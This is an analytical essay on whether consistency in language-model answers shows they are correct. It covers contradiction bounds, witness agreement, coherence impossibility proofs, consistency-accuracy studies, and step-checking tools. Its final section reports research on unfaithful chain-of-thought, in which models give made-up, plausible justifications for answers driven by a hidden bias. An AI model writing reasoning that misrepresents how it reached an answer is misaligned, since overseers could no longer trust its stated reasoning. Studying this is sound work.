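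Lean checks whether the proof is valid, but it cannot check whether the formal statement is the Unique Games Conjecture. To show that a task is NP-hard, a mathematician describes a fast procedure that converts every problem of the relevant kind into that task. If a formal definition left out the word "fast", the procedure could solve each problem by trying every possibility, however long that took, and then output one of two ready-made puzzles depending on the answer. The resulting theorem would be nearly trivial, and Lean would accept it under the same name.

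Experts can rule out such a mistake by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, which are far shorter than the proof. They don't need to compare the intermediate steps with English, because Lean checks that each one follows. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, so an added premise like GPT-5's would stand out from the few that mathematicians normally use. A hospital report has no standard list of premises. Each of its sentences is a premise, and mistranslating any of them can create or hide a contradiction.

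## Whether consistency shows that answers are correct

Contradictions set a lower limit on the number of wrong answers. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 pairs of questions, without repeating any question, and the two answers contradict each other in 60 of the pairs, or 30 per cent. Each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 60 of the 400 answers are wrong and accuracy is at most 85 per cent. With groups of three, like the night-shift sentences, contradictions in 30 per cent of the groups would show only that at least 10 per cent of the answers are wrong.

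The minimum number of false statements is lower when contradictory groups overlap. If "Dana had no key" contradicts each of 20 other statements in a report, one false statement could account for all 20 contradictions. In general, the minimum is the smallest number of statements one could remove to leave no contradictory group.

The answers in a consistent pair could be right or wrong. Suppose each pair consists of a yes-or-no question and its negation. A contradictory pair then contains exactly one wrong answer, while a consistent pair contains none or two. The number of wrong answers could range from 60, if all the answers in the 140 consistent pairs are right, to 340, if they are all wrong. Reversing every answer would leave the consistency score at 70 per cent but could lower accuracy from 85 per cent to 15 per cent.

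Contradictory forecasts are also provably less accurate than they could be. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each makes them add up to 1 and improves their average score by d²/4, whatever happens. For example, forecasts of 60 and 60 per cent score 0.26, and correcting them to 50 and 50 gives 0.25. The gain is small, so most of a forecaster's error usually comes from something other than inconsistency.

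### Consistent falsehoods

True claims never contradict each other, but false claims are often consistent too. Imagine a report that states, for each of ten nurses, whether she had a key. There are 1,024 possible reports, all of them consistent, but only one is entirely true. A rule such as "every nurse on the night shift had a key" eliminates some of the reports, but a consistency check can't show which of the rest is true.

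Forecasts can also be consistent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure would give a perfect score to a forecaster who was certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150 per cent. The forecasts would fit a single probability distribution, but nearly all the confident ones would be wrong.

These examples show that consistency does not prove an answer is correct. Consistency could still be evidence of correctness if models that make mistakes usually contradict themselves.

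### When agreement is evidence

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for treating agreement as evidence. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story is probably true, because they could have told many false ones instead.

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and each witness asserts it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Bayes' rule gives

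odds after n witnesses assert the claim = odds before × (0.7 / 0.3)ⁿ

One witness raises the probability of the claim to 70 per cent, and three raise it to 93 per cent. The formula assumes that the witnesses are independent given the facts, so that if the claim is false, one witness's mistake does not make another's more likely.

Repeated samples from one model usually break this assumption. The model draws each sample separately, but they all depend on the same training, so a falsehood the model has learned will tend to appear in all of them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all the witnesses are repeating a single source, which is as reliable as one witness. The probability that all n assert the claim is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ if it is true, and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ if it is false.

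| Witnesses who all assert the claim | Probability that it is true, if they are independent | Probability, if they may share a source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 71% |

In the last column, the probability rises at first and then falls back towards 70 per cent, because unanimous agreement among many witnesses suggests that they are repeating one source. Forty identical samples would then provide little more evidence than one.

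The number of possible answers matters too. Suppose two independent witnesses each have a 40 per cent chance of giving the right answer and otherwise choose a wrong one at random. If there are N equally likely answers and the two witnesses agree, the probability that they are right is

0.4² / [0.4² + 0.6² / (N − 1)]

This is 57 per cent with four options and 99.8 per cent with a thousand. The figures differ because two people who guess on a multiple-choice question will often pick the same option, but will rarely guess the same three-digit number.

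Another philosopher, Laurence BonJour, argued in 1985 that agreement could make a story credible even if no single report had any credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson showed that this fails in the witness model. A witness with no credibility is equally likely to assert the claim whether it is true or false, so each report multiplies the odds by 1, and any number of them leaves the odds unchanged. Huemer later argued for different definitions of independence and of having no credibility, under which agreement could help, but his earlier definitions remain standard.

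A tester needs some reason to think that a model's individual answers are better than guesses before treating their agreement as evidence that they are correct. On a question that invites a popular misconception, a model may be more likely to give a particular answer when that answer is false than when it is true. Each repetition of the answer should then lower the tester's confidence in it.

### Coherence and truth

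Witnesses can also support each other by saying different things. One might report that Dana signed for a key, and another that she unlocked the pharmacy. Philosophers use "coherence" for how well a set of claims fits together. Coherence requires more than logical consistency, because two unrelated claims are consistent but don't support each other.

It would be convenient if a more coherent set of claims were always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no measure of coherence based on probabilities can guarantee this. They assume that each claim comes from a separate source, that the sources are independent and equally reliable, and that x is the probability that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it reports the claim if it is true. For two claims,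 the probability that both are true after both sources report them is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²)

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities, before any reports, that none, one or both of the claims are false. Their example compares two pairs of claims:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both true, before any reports | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly one true, before any reports | 70% | 10% |
| Neither true, before any reports | 10% | 80% |
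| Both true, after reports from good sources (x = 0.1) | 74% | 85% |
| Both true, after reports from poor sources (x = 0.5) | 35% | 29% |

The second pair is more likely to be true if the sources are reliable, and the first pair is more likely to be true if they are unreliable. So whichever pair a measure ranks as more coherent is less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

Bovens and Hartmann give a second example to address the objection that the first pair was more likely to be true from the start. It compares two sets of three claims, each set starting with a 5 per cent chance of being entirely true. The order still changes. With good sources, the chance is 61 per cent for the first set and 65 per cent for the second, but with poor sources it is 17 per cent for the first and 15 per cent for the second.

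Olsson (2005) gave a separate but similar proof in *The Impossibility of Coherence* and expanded the argument in a book, *Against Coherence*. According to Huemer's (2006) review, also titled *Against Coherence*, the book concludes that high coherence does not guarantee a high probability of truth, and that more coherence does not generally make truth more likely, even when other things are equal.

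Defenders of coherence have several replies, and *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007) sets out some of them. Bovens and Hartmann themselves doubt the assumption that any two sets of claims can be ranked by coherence. Both results also concern guarantees that would hold for every possible set of claims. A measure that fails for some invented sets could still track truth in the answers that language models give, and researchers have to test by experiment whether it does.

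### Whether more consistent models are more accurate

Once the outcomes were known, Paleka and colleagues compared their forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores. The table shows the correlations for some of their ten checks, using the measure based on betting profits. A positive number means that forecasters with smaller violations tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
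|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks on conditional probability did best on both sets of questions, possibly because a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes the Negation check but fails these two. On the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent on Negation were, if anything, less accurate.

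The correlation also depends on the measure used. For the same forecasts on the website questions, the correlation for ExpEvidence was 0.20 with the betting measure and 0.77 with the frequentist one.

Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters. They used eight language models, with and without written reasoning. With a dozen forecasters, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87 for a measured correlation of 0.60, and from about −0.77 to 0.27 for one of −0.36. The two results for Negation could therefore both come from a weak positive relationship. The correlation of 0.92 for Cond is much harder to explain by chance, since its interval would start at about 0.73.

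They also left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because including models that are bad at everything would have strengthened the correlation and favoured their hypothesis. But someone who uses a consistency check because the outcomes are still unknown can't tell which forecasters to leave out. The correlations apply to forecasters that beat chance, and a tester would need other evidence that a new forecaster does.

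General ability may explain part of the relationship, since a better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared their results with scores on college-level questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models that doesn't test forecasting. Errors on the exam correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency score was only slightly more strongly correlated, at 0.62 and 0.49. Cond had a clearly stronger correlation than the exam on both sets, so it probably measures something more specific than general ability.

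Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship among their fifteen models, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings by coherence and by Brier score. However, the models differed little in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed betting profit varied by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy.

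Two things could raise this correlation even if coherence is not a sign of knowledge. First, some of the models finished training after the dates of the forecasts, as Andrews and Sarkar note, so their training data may have included the share prices. A model that had memorised the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. Second, incoherence directly worsens the Brier score, as in the example of 60 and 60 per cent. This effect is small, but the differences between these models are small too.

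#### Accuracy that forces consistency

A similar effect occurs with yes-or-no answers. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 14 models 40 arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Each argument appeared in four versions with the same correct verdict. One used ordinary words, one replaced the main terms with nonsense words, and the other two repeated these with the premises in reverse order. A model counted as consistent on an argument if it gave the same verdict on all four versions, whether or not that verdict was correct.

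Across the models, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.88. Much of this arises because a model that is almost always right must also be almost always consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 0.4 per cent of the questions. Each argument had four questions, so a wrong answer could make the model inconsistent on at most one argument, and it had to be consistent on at least 98.4 per cent of them. Six of the 14 models were more than 95 per cent accurate, so they could not be very inconsistent. Among the other eight, the correlation was about 0.44, which with so few models cannot be distinguished from no correlation.

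Llama 3.2 3B, one of those eight, shows how a weak model can look consistent. For 75 per cent of the arguments, it gave the same verdict on all four versions, but its accuracy was only 59 per cent. It accepted just 16 per cent of the valid arguments, so it was mostly answering "incorrect" regardless of the argument. A model that always answered "incorrect" would have been perfectly consistent but right only 52.5 per cent of the time.

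#### The negative correlation among smaller models

In some groups of models, the more consistent ones tend to be less accurate. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded each question in six multiple-choice tests five times and gave every version to 34 models. They measured how often a model chose the same option for the original question and all five rewordings. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models.

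Lunardi and colleagues suggest that small models repeat the same answer because they understand little of the question, but they say this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also wrong most often. Their accuracy figures suggest that some small models choose the same option number every time, which would explain it. Six of the smaller models had almost identical scores on every test. All six scored about 22 per cent on one, 25 on another and 27 on a third, and they averaged 24 per cent overall. Different models are very unlikely to match so closely unless they all choose the same option. A model that always answers "1" is perfectly consistent, and with four options it will be right about a quarter of the time.

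The negative correlation therefore probably comes from including models that couldn't do the task. It is still a useful warning, because a tester who didn't have the right answers would have ranked those six models among the best.

### Whether a model's consistent answers are more likely to be right

Someone who has already chosen a model needs to know which of its answers to trust. A correlation across models doesn't help, since it only compares one model with another.

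Ding (2026) studied this question in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. The answers came from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which date from 2025 and do not reason at length before answering. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. For each question, a model gave 50 answers, and Ding compared the share that matched the most common answer with whether that answer was right.

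Consistency and accuracy were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and from 0.31 to 0.59 on the mathematics questions. The witness calculation would predict this difference, because wrong answers match by chance much more often when there are only four options.

These are some of the results for the science questions:

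| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Correlation | Wrong when at least 80% of answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers, but it was no more accurate than the mini version. Nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The last column is more useful to a user than the correlation because it gives the risk of trusting a repeated answer.

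Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35 per cent of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56 per cent. Both models also chose option D less often than they should have, whatever it contained. A preference for certain positions makes a model's answers agree whether or not they are correct, so a tester should shuffle the options between samples.

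Different models can share errors too. Ding also gave three Claude models 48 science questions, 46 of which GPT-4.1 had answered. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about 5 expected by chance. GPT-4.1 shared 10 of 15 wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 of 12 with Claude Opus 4.7, although the Opus result could be due to chance. Ding also suspects that a few of the official answers are mistaken, in which case some of these shared "errors" were correct.

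The low correlations may not hold for other models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Ding found a correlation of 0.74 between agreement and correctness, based on 48 questions with ten answers each. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correlation was 0.44. As with GPT-4.1, the model with the most consistent answers was not the most accurate.

#### Agreement between runs of an agent

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents, which are models that take actions such as searching for documents before they answer. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, and the questions required information from more than one document. Mehta called a model's ten runs on a question consistent if they contained at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they contained at least four. An agent could therefore count as consistent without always giving the same answer.

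| Model | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent | Correlation between number of sequences and accuracy, controlling for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | −0.16 |

Consistent results were much more accurate for every model, partly because easy questions lead to both consistent behaviour and right answers. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship remained strong for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

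On the 36 hardest questions, 52 of 61 consistent results were marked wrong, partly because of how the questions were selected and scored. Mehta defined a hard question as one on which the four models' average accuracy was below 40 per cent, so most results on these questions had to be wrong, consistent or not. The scoring program also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the official answer was "Pasek & Paul". About 30 per cent of the 52 were scoring mistakes of this kind, so about 36 of the 61 consistent results were actually wrong, which is still more than half. With a more lenient scoring rule, consistent results on the hard questions were 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than inconsistent ones, so consistency was still some evidence of correctness.

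The control for difficulty, by contrast, may make the last column of the table understate the relationship between a model's consistency and its accuracy. The model's own results count towards the average that defines how hard a question is, so controlling for that average removes some of the relationship.

Agreement between runs can be used to filter out bad answers. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, 87 to 88 per cent of the accepted answers were right for three of the models, compared with 74 to 82 per cent for single runs. The filter accepted answers to 54 to 62 per cent of the questions. It barely helped for Gemini, raising accuracy from 72 to 73 per cent. Why agreement works may matter even to a user who only wants a filter, because if it works mainly by picking out easy questions, it will become less useful when most of the questions are hard.

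Agreement was also a better guide to correctness than the models' stated confidence. Mehta paired wrong results with right ones and measured how often each signal gave the wrong one the worse score. For the three models in this comparison, agreement did so 65 to 74 per cent of the time and stated confidence 48 to 55 per cent, which is close to guessing.

### CRTBench

Some tests described as measuring consistency also measure correctness, so they cannot be used to find out how the two are related. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses CRTBench, a set of 350 families of questions. Each family has a base question and four reformulations whose answers follow from the answer to the base question.

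One base question gives two premises, that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. Another asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". A third asks whether the ground is not wet, which changes the right answer from "yes" to "no".

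Gu and Chen count a family of five questions as consistent only if a model answers all of them correctly. This "family consistency" cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the base questions, because a family with a wrong base answer fails. Their finding that every model scored lower on consistency than on base accuracy was therefore almost guaranteed. A model would also count as inconsistent if it gave five wrong answers that agreed with each other.

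The results still prove that the models contradicted themselves, because a correct answer to the base question conflicts with a wrong answer to a reformulation. The share of families with a contradiction is at least base accuracy minus family consistency, and at most the share of families that failed.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Families with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
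| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 38.6% to 39.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 10.6% to 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 12.3% to 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 6.3% to 13.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 1.7% to 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself in at least 135 of the 350 families, so at least 135 of its 1,750 answers were wrong. Gu and Chen's results for each type of reformulation imply that the true number was between about 150 and 170. The lower limit is close to the true number here because the model almost always got the base question right and rarely made the same mistake throughout a family.

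Most of the gap between 98.9 and 60.3 per cent arises because the reformulations are harder than the base questions and because a model has to answer all five questions in a family correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered about 91 per cent of all the questions correctly. If its errors had been independent and equally common on every question, it would have answered all five correctly in about 62 per cent of the families. An ordinary accuracy score over all 1,750 questions would also have shown that the model had a problem.

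CRTBench gives more information about which reformulations cause errors. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its reformulation correctly 98.7 per cent of the time when the reformulation only changed the question to the passive voice, but 72.4 per cent of the time when it used the contrapositive. This is good evidence that the logic causes the difficulty, not unfamiliar wording, although all the questions come from templates.

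High reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with nested negations but caused many failures on questions about "all" and "some". There, the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250 and was wrong every time. Family consistency for these questions fell from 92 to 20 per cent. A model that gave this answer to all five questions in a family would be wrong without contradicting itself. Gu and Chen's breakdown shows that this could have happened in at most five of the 40 failed families, so the other 35 or more contained real contradictions.

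### What a sound validation needs

Researchers testing whether consistency predicts correctness have to score the two separately. The consistency score should depend only on the model's answers, as it does in the studies by Poddar et al. and Lunardi et al. Researchers should also check the accuracy scores by hand, because the strict wording rule in Mehta's study made consistent results on hard questions look worse than inconsistent ones.

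Results for models and for individual answers need separate analyses. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and usually agrees with itself, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and often disagrees with itself. Within each model, agreement is unrelated to whether an answer is right. If a researcher pools all the answers, those with high agreement will still be right more often, because more of them come from the better model. This would help someone choose between the models, but not decide whether to trust a particular answer from either one.

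For individual answers, the main factor to control for is the difficulty of the question. A researcher can estimate difficulty from the accuracy of other models, then compare consistent and inconsistent answers to questions of similar difficulty. For comparisons between models, the main factor is general ability. Paleka and colleagues' comparison with an unrelated exam is a good start, but it would be more useful to measure how much a consistency score adds once the exam results are known. Models from the same developer or with similar training should not count as fully independent examples.

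A study should also report how often consistent answers are wrong, because correlations that seem similar can come with different error rates. On Ding's science questions, correlations of 0.35 and 0.20 corresponded to error rates of 36 and 48 per cent among answers with high agreement.

Finally, researchers should run the same checks on simple programs that know nothing about the questions:

| Program | Checks it passes | Accuracy |
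|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the first of four options | Rewording the question | About 25% |
| Always answers that a conclusion does not follow | All four versions of every argument in Poddar and colleagues' test | 52.5% |
| Always forecasts 50% | Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence | Brier score of 0.25 |
| Is certain of one arbitrary outcome | Every check on probabilities | Usually very poor |

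If one of these programs scores as well as a real model, the check can't distinguish knowledge from mere consistency, and the researcher needs to add checks that the program fails. Shuffling the options would expose the first program, and the Cond check would expose the third. The fourth passes every possible consistency check on probabilities, so only a comparison with real outcomes can expose it.

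## Whether checking written steps measures reasoning quality

A right answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was good. Written reasoning can meet or fail each of four criteria separately: the final answer is right, the steps don't contradict each other, each step follows from the earlier ones, and the steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

Suppose an incident report states that every nurse on the night shift had a key, that Dana was a nurse on that shift, and that Eli worked the shift and had a key. A user asks whether Dana had a key, and a model writes: "Eli worked the night shift and had a key. Dana worked the same shift. So Dana had a key." The answer is right and the three sentences are consistent, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two, which could also be true if Dana were a porter without a key. The conclusion depends on the rule that every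 nurse on the shift had a key, which the model left out.

Whether a checker detects this depends on which premises it allows. VeriCoT looks for missing premises in the source text, so it would probably find the rule about nurses and accept the conclusion. LogicTrack tests each step against only the premises the model states, so it should reject the conclusion. Neither checker can determine how the model arrived at "yes". The model may have applied the rule and described its reasoning badly, or it may answer "yes" to most questions. Researchers call the match between written reasoning and the process behind the answer "faithfulness". This differs from the faithful formalisation of a sentence.

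### How researchers validate step checkers

Precision is the share of a checker's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real faults it reports. Suppose 20 out of 100 solutions contain a faulty step, and a checker flags 25 solutions, 15 of which are faulty. Its precision is 15/25, or 60 per cent, and its recall is 15/20, or 75 per cent.

The same checker scores higher if a researcher measures the precision of its approvals instead. It approved 75 solutions, of which 70 were sound, giving a precision of 93 per cent. Readers therefore need to know which of the two measures a paper reports.

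The most direct way to validate a checker is to compare its verdicts with human judgements of each step. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first faulty step, if any, in 3,400 solutions written by twelve models. They ignored the steps after that because these are hard to classify. For example, if a model calculates that x is 2 when it should be 3, its next step may be valid algebra with the wrong number.

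A checker gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies the right step, and for a sound solution only if it reports no fault. If a and b are its success rates on faulty and sound solutions, its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that approves everything has an a of 0 and a b of 1, so it scores 0, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. (The more usual F1 score applies the same formula to precision and recall.)

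Human labels can show whether a checker finds the mistakes that models actually make, but experts often disagree on the labels. For one benchmark, three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three gave the same label. They discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most debatable reasoning, and a checker will probably do worse on unfiltered solutions.

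Researchers still use ProcessBench to test checkers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a checker trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low on it, which suggests that such labels are a poor substitute for human labels. But the solutions in ProcessBench came from Qwen and Llama models available in 2024, so a good score doesn't show that a checker can follow the much longer reasoning of current models.

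Inserting errors on purpose takes less work than finding a model's own mistakes. MathCheck, an earlier benchmark, did this with school arithmetic, and Clover's developers did it with programs. The tester knows where each error is, so recall is easy to calculate. However, a planted error may be easier to spot than a model's own mistake, which often looks plausible and affects the steps after it. Such a test shows whether a checker can catch the errors the testers thought of, but not how many others it will miss.

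The easiest way to test a step checker is to see whether the reasoning it approves leads to right answers. This is a weak test, because faulty steps often lead to right answers too. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5 per cent of those for school arithmetic and 51.8 per cent of those for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. A perfect step checker would reject 259 of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, and a test based on final answers would count all 259 rejections as mistakes. The same test would give a perfect score to a program that ignored the steps and only compared each final answer with an answer key.

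### Results for VeriCoT and LogicTrack

Feng and colleagues validated VeriCoT against final answers, without human labels for the steps. They use "precision" to mean the share of approved reasoning chains that ended in a right answer. The last two columns of this table are derived from their figures.

| Questions | Chains approved | Approved chains with a right answer | Rejected chains with a right answer | Right answers that VeriCoT approved |
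|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 56% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 26% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 17% |

Feng and colleagues describe VeriCoT's approval as a strong predictor of a right answer, which is true of the logic puzzles but not of the biomedical questions. On those, approved chains were right only about 4 percentage points more often than rejected ones, so a rejection was almost no evidence of a wrong answer. It could still be evidence of a gap in the reasoning, but the final answers don't show whether it was.

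They also compared VeriCoT with two other solver-based checkers: Explanation-Refiner, which they adapted from a system for correcting explanations, and one that translated each step directly into formulas. On tax law, Explanation-Refiner approved only 6.8 per cent of chains and direct translation only 4.8 per cent, but 92 and 94 per cent of those chains, respectively, had right answers. VeriCoT approved two to three times as many chains, but a somewhat smaller share of them had right answers. On biomedicine, only 72 per cent of the chains that passed direct translation had right answers, compared with 76 per cent of all chains in that test.

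Hu and colleagues had no human labels for LogicTrack's steps either, and scored them with LogicTrack's own solver-based check. For each of the seven models, the average share of steps that failed this check was lower with LogicTrack than without it, by 8 to 23 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 8 points.

Some of LogicTrack's results suggest that many of the steps that failed its check were sound. Without LogicTrack's help, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered 99 per cent of the questions in ProntoQA, a set of simple artificial deduction puzzles, yet 64 per cent of its steps failed the check. GPT-5-nano got every answer right on the same puzzles, and only 11 per cent of its steps failed. The more likely explanation is that Gemini wrote its steps in a way that was harder to translate, though it may have reasoned badly and still reached the right answers.

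Another experiment tested the two parts of LogicTrack's score separately. On tax law, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by 11.0 points when the score depended only on whether the premises were acceptable and consistent, and by 9.6 points when it depended only on whether the solver could verify the conclusion. The gains were similar even though 49 per cent of steps failed in the first case and 8 per cent in the second.

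Steps that a checker cannot verify also affect the results for later steps. VeriCoT leaves an untranslatable step out of its accepted set, so later steps that depend on it may fail too. LogicTrack keeps a step that still fails after two rewrites, and later steps can use its conclusion as a premise. If the second of five steps fails and the last three build on it, only 20 per cent of the steps may count as failed, even though the check has established only the first. Hu and colleagues' strictest measure avoids this by counting a problem only if the answer is right and every step passes.

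Checking written steps doesn't help measure reasoning quality when a model writes none. Qwen2.5-7B got 88 per cent of one set of science questions right without writing out steps, but LogicTrack recorded its reasoning as 100 per cent unverified.

### Deduction over longer chains

Researchers can also test whether a model's steps follow by comparing them with a known solution. In *DeduCE*, Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025) give a model a problem and the first k steps of a correct solution, then measure how often the model gets the right value l steps, or "hops", later. Raising k shows how well the model handles more premises, and raising l shows how far it can reason from them.

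*DeduCE* used 165 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with the numbers changed so that models could not repeat memorised answers. Across six models, mostly from 2024, the success rate fell by 15 to 30 per cent as the number of hops (successive reasoning steps) rose from one to five. Extra premises made little difference, although these short problems allowed no more than seven. On longer artificial problems, extra premises also reduced accuracy, but the number of hops had a larger effect. A later version of the paper adds that fine-tuning and tools removed some errors, but accuracy still declined as the number of hops rose.

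Accuracy could decline over successive hops even if later deductions were no harder than earlier ones. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its accuracy will fall from 95 per cent after one hop to 77 per cent after five (0.95⁵). Many of the errors were in arithmetic, so the measure also partly reflects how well a model calculates.

All six models scored 100 per cent on the original problems, which Pandey and colleagues attribute to memorisation. But they built the reference solutions from the models' own answers to those problems, and kept only problems that passed their checks for every model. The perfect scores were therefore partly a result of the selection. DeduCE also requires a correct solution, so it can compare models but can't check an answer to a problem with no known solution.

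### Reversed questions

A model can write a valid argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this by asking models whether X exceeds Y and, separately, whether Y exceeds X. If X and Y differ, one answer must be "yes" and the other "no". A model that gives the same answer to both, with a plausible justification each time, seems to be fitting its reasoning to an answer it was already biased towards.

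In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, giving reasons such as India being in the northern hemisphere. When they swapped the two places, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. In other cases, models gave the same film different release dates when answering the two questions.

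The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

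| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.04% |

A low rate of unfaithful pairs partly reflects accuracy, because a model that is always right cannot meet the first condition. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the rate, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an earlier model, was about as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, yet only 0.45 per cent of its pairs were unfaithful. More reasoning didn't always lower the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it had room for much longer reasoning, because it made up reasons for its answers to some questions that it had previously declined to answer.

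Arcuschin and colleagues considered several other explanations. To test for chance, they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76 per cent of the unfaithful pairs still qualified as unfaithful. About a quarter of these models' unfaithful pairs may therefore have been noise. To test for ambiguity, they repeated the geographical questions with places that differed in latitude but had almost the same longitude, or the reverse, and the pattern remained.

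The wording of a question may also change which facts a model recalls, and this is harder to rule out. If a model recalls one release date when asked whether a film came out earlier and another when asked whether it came out later, its reasoning may accurately reflect what it recalled each time. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the changes were systematic and the model's internal activity partly revealed its leaning before it began to reason. They describe this evidence as preliminary. Passing the test doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a model that leaves the same bad reason out of its written steps every time will give consistent answers.

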